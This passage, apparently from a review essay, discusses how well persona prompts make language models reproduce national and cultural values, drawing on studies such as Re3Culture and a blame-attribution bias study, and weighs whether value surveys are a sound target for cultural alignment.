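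Extreme personas raised the match rate in every model, by between 0.01 and 0.12. But Lakerveld acknowledges that this may come from anchoring, in which a persona described as favouring independence leads the model to choose whatever value and action sound independent. Mixed personas, which Lakerveld considers most like real people, improved least, and with one model they widened the distance significantly. Current models may still be more consistent than older ones. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), whose method the thesis extends, the highest match rate was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini, and most of GPT-3.5's were below 0.25. But the two studies used different scenarios.

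No people answered the dilemmas, so the thesis measures whether personas are consistent, not whether they resemble real people. Some people who care about the climate still take flights, so a persona that always acted on its stated values could be less realistic than one that sometimes didn't. Choosing from six listed actions is also more like filling in a questionnaire than writing an email.

### People's own values and their view of their culture

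*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset collected from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed the 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and Hofstede's Values Survey Module. They also chose realistic situations that they considered culturally revealing, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote a response. They did this once based on what they personally considered right and once based on what they believed their community expects.

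Personal values and perceived expectations were similar but not the same. Simulated respondents were closer to the perceived expectations in nearly all the cultures tested. This fits the worry that personas reproduce a group's reputation, though here it is the group's reputation among its own members. The simulated respondents also resembled adults under 45 more than older people.

A persona that stands in for survey respondents, or a forecast of their answers, should match people's personal values, because respondents to the World Values Survey and the Schwartz questionnaires answer about themselves. By that standard, the simulations in Re3Culture erred in the wrong direction, perhaps partly because prompting a model to answer as an average Jordanian encourages it to describe what is typical.

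When a model adapts to a user, however, perceived expectations are the better guide, as long as the model doesn't attribute them to the user. A woman in Amman who writes to her landlord needs to know what he will consider polite, even if she finds the formality pointless. Perceived expectations can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues warn that such perceptions favour highly visible norms and may lag behind changes in what people actually value.

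Re3Culture also tests whether people's survey answers match the values they prioritize in specific situations. When a participant ranked one value above another in a situation, their Schwartz survey answers put the two in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One reason is that priorities change with the subject. On average, conformity mattered more than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but self-direction mattered about three times as much as conformity in questions about personal life choices.

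If people's own answers predict so little, a persona that reproduced those answers perfectly would not predict much more. But measurement error must account for part of the weak 53% result, because the short questionnaire has only two questions for most values and a language model translated the values people named in each situation into Schwartz's ten. The test also concerns individuals, while cultural prompting concerns groups. Individual quirks cancel out in a group average, so a country's average answers might predict its average priorities considerably better.

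### Checking a persona with a value questionnaire

Some researchers use a value questionnaire to check that a persona prompt has worked before they study something else. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues did this in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), a study of 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They changed the sex of the people involved and had four models judge the narrator. The odds that a model blamed the narrator were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman instead of a man.

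To find out whether this bias depends on culture, they repeated the test on 766 conflicts with personas from 19 countries, including Egypt, Norway and Pakistan. The bias appeared for every country in all three models they could analyse. It was not clearly related to a country's gender equality, although Krys and colleagues found in 2018 that people's tendency to view women more favourably is weaker in more equal societies. Either the models' bias is the same across the cultures they portray, or the personas changed how the models described themselves without changing how they judged the conflicts.

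The check was supposed to help here. Under the same persona prompts, each model rated the 57 values of the Schwartz Value Survey. Sharma and colleagues combined the ratings into seven broad orientations, such as hierarchy and egalitarianism, and compared their order with the order among people in the same country. Seven orientations form 21 pairs, and the measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 21

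Value priorities are broadly similar around the world, so a persona can have a high tau without being specific to its country. Suppose Danes and Egyptians order only three of the 21 pairs differently. A model that gave the Danish order for every persona would score 1 for Denmark and (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71, for Egypt. Researchers could detect this by also comparing the Egyptian persona with Danish data. The persona is specific to Egypt only if it matches the Egyptian data better than the Danish data.

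Comparing a persona's survey answers with Egyptian data would prove little if the scale is not equivalent, because translation effects in the data could make an accurate persona appear to fail. A model that has learned the stereotype of Egyptians, or was trained on the survey's published results, could pass without applying Egyptian values to anything else. Passing shows only that the country's name affected the questionnaire answers and that the model associates roughly the right values with it. Failing would be more informative, because it would suggest that the prompt did not work even on the easiest task.

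Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not show whether personas behave like people from the country. To test that, they would need people in several of the 19 countries to judge a sample of the same conflicts. If the personas behave like those people, their verdicts should differ between the countries where people's verdicts differ.

### Are national surveys the wrong target?

Some critics would expect survey answers to transfer poorly because they think surveys measure the wrong thing. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that survey-based tests go "astray" because they record differences in class and education, which often have nothing to do with what a group regards as its culture. Their example is fado music, which Portuguese people of every educational level love. They add that matching one country's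 statistics would limit a model to a single culture. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects that researchers define alignment as resemblance to a benchmark without explaining why the benchmark matters. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025) argues that surveys miss how values appear when people use AI systems. Conversely, *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out that a model may express a cultural perspective in its writing that questionnaires overlook.

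A model that changes its answers with the prompt is not limited to one culture. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines alignment as reproducing the whole distribution of a population's views, including disagreements between classes. Alignment therefore need not mean matching a national average, since people who share cultural tastes, such as a love of fado, can still disagree about issues such as abortion.

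The best reply, though, is that surveys have no clear replacement. Branco and colleagues propose factual questions that anyone raised in the country could answer, such as who its first king was, and their rules exclude questions of opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% of their 327 questions about Portugal correctly by default and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese context, which suggests that a model may know a culture without assuming it. But a model could answer every question correctly and know nothing about Portuguese values. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote the candidate questions and so largely decided what counted as Portuguese culture, whereas a national survey asks a thousand or more people of all ages. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) calls surveys useful scaffolds for early work on alignment and stresses the need for representative data from the communities concerned.

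This reply supports using surveys as evidence of what people say they value, and therefore as a target for forecasts and simulated respondents, but not as a target when a model writes emails or gives advice. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* concedes that moving closer to a country on the Inglehart-Welzel map does not necessarily make a model's writing or decisions more appropriate there.

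Asking people which of two replies they prefer would not solve the problem either. Yao and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for their preferences in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A developer who wants to know whether a persona prompt makes emails more suitable for Jordanian readers would do better to have Jordanians write the same emails, explain what they took into account, and rate the model's drafts separately for appropriateness and general quality.
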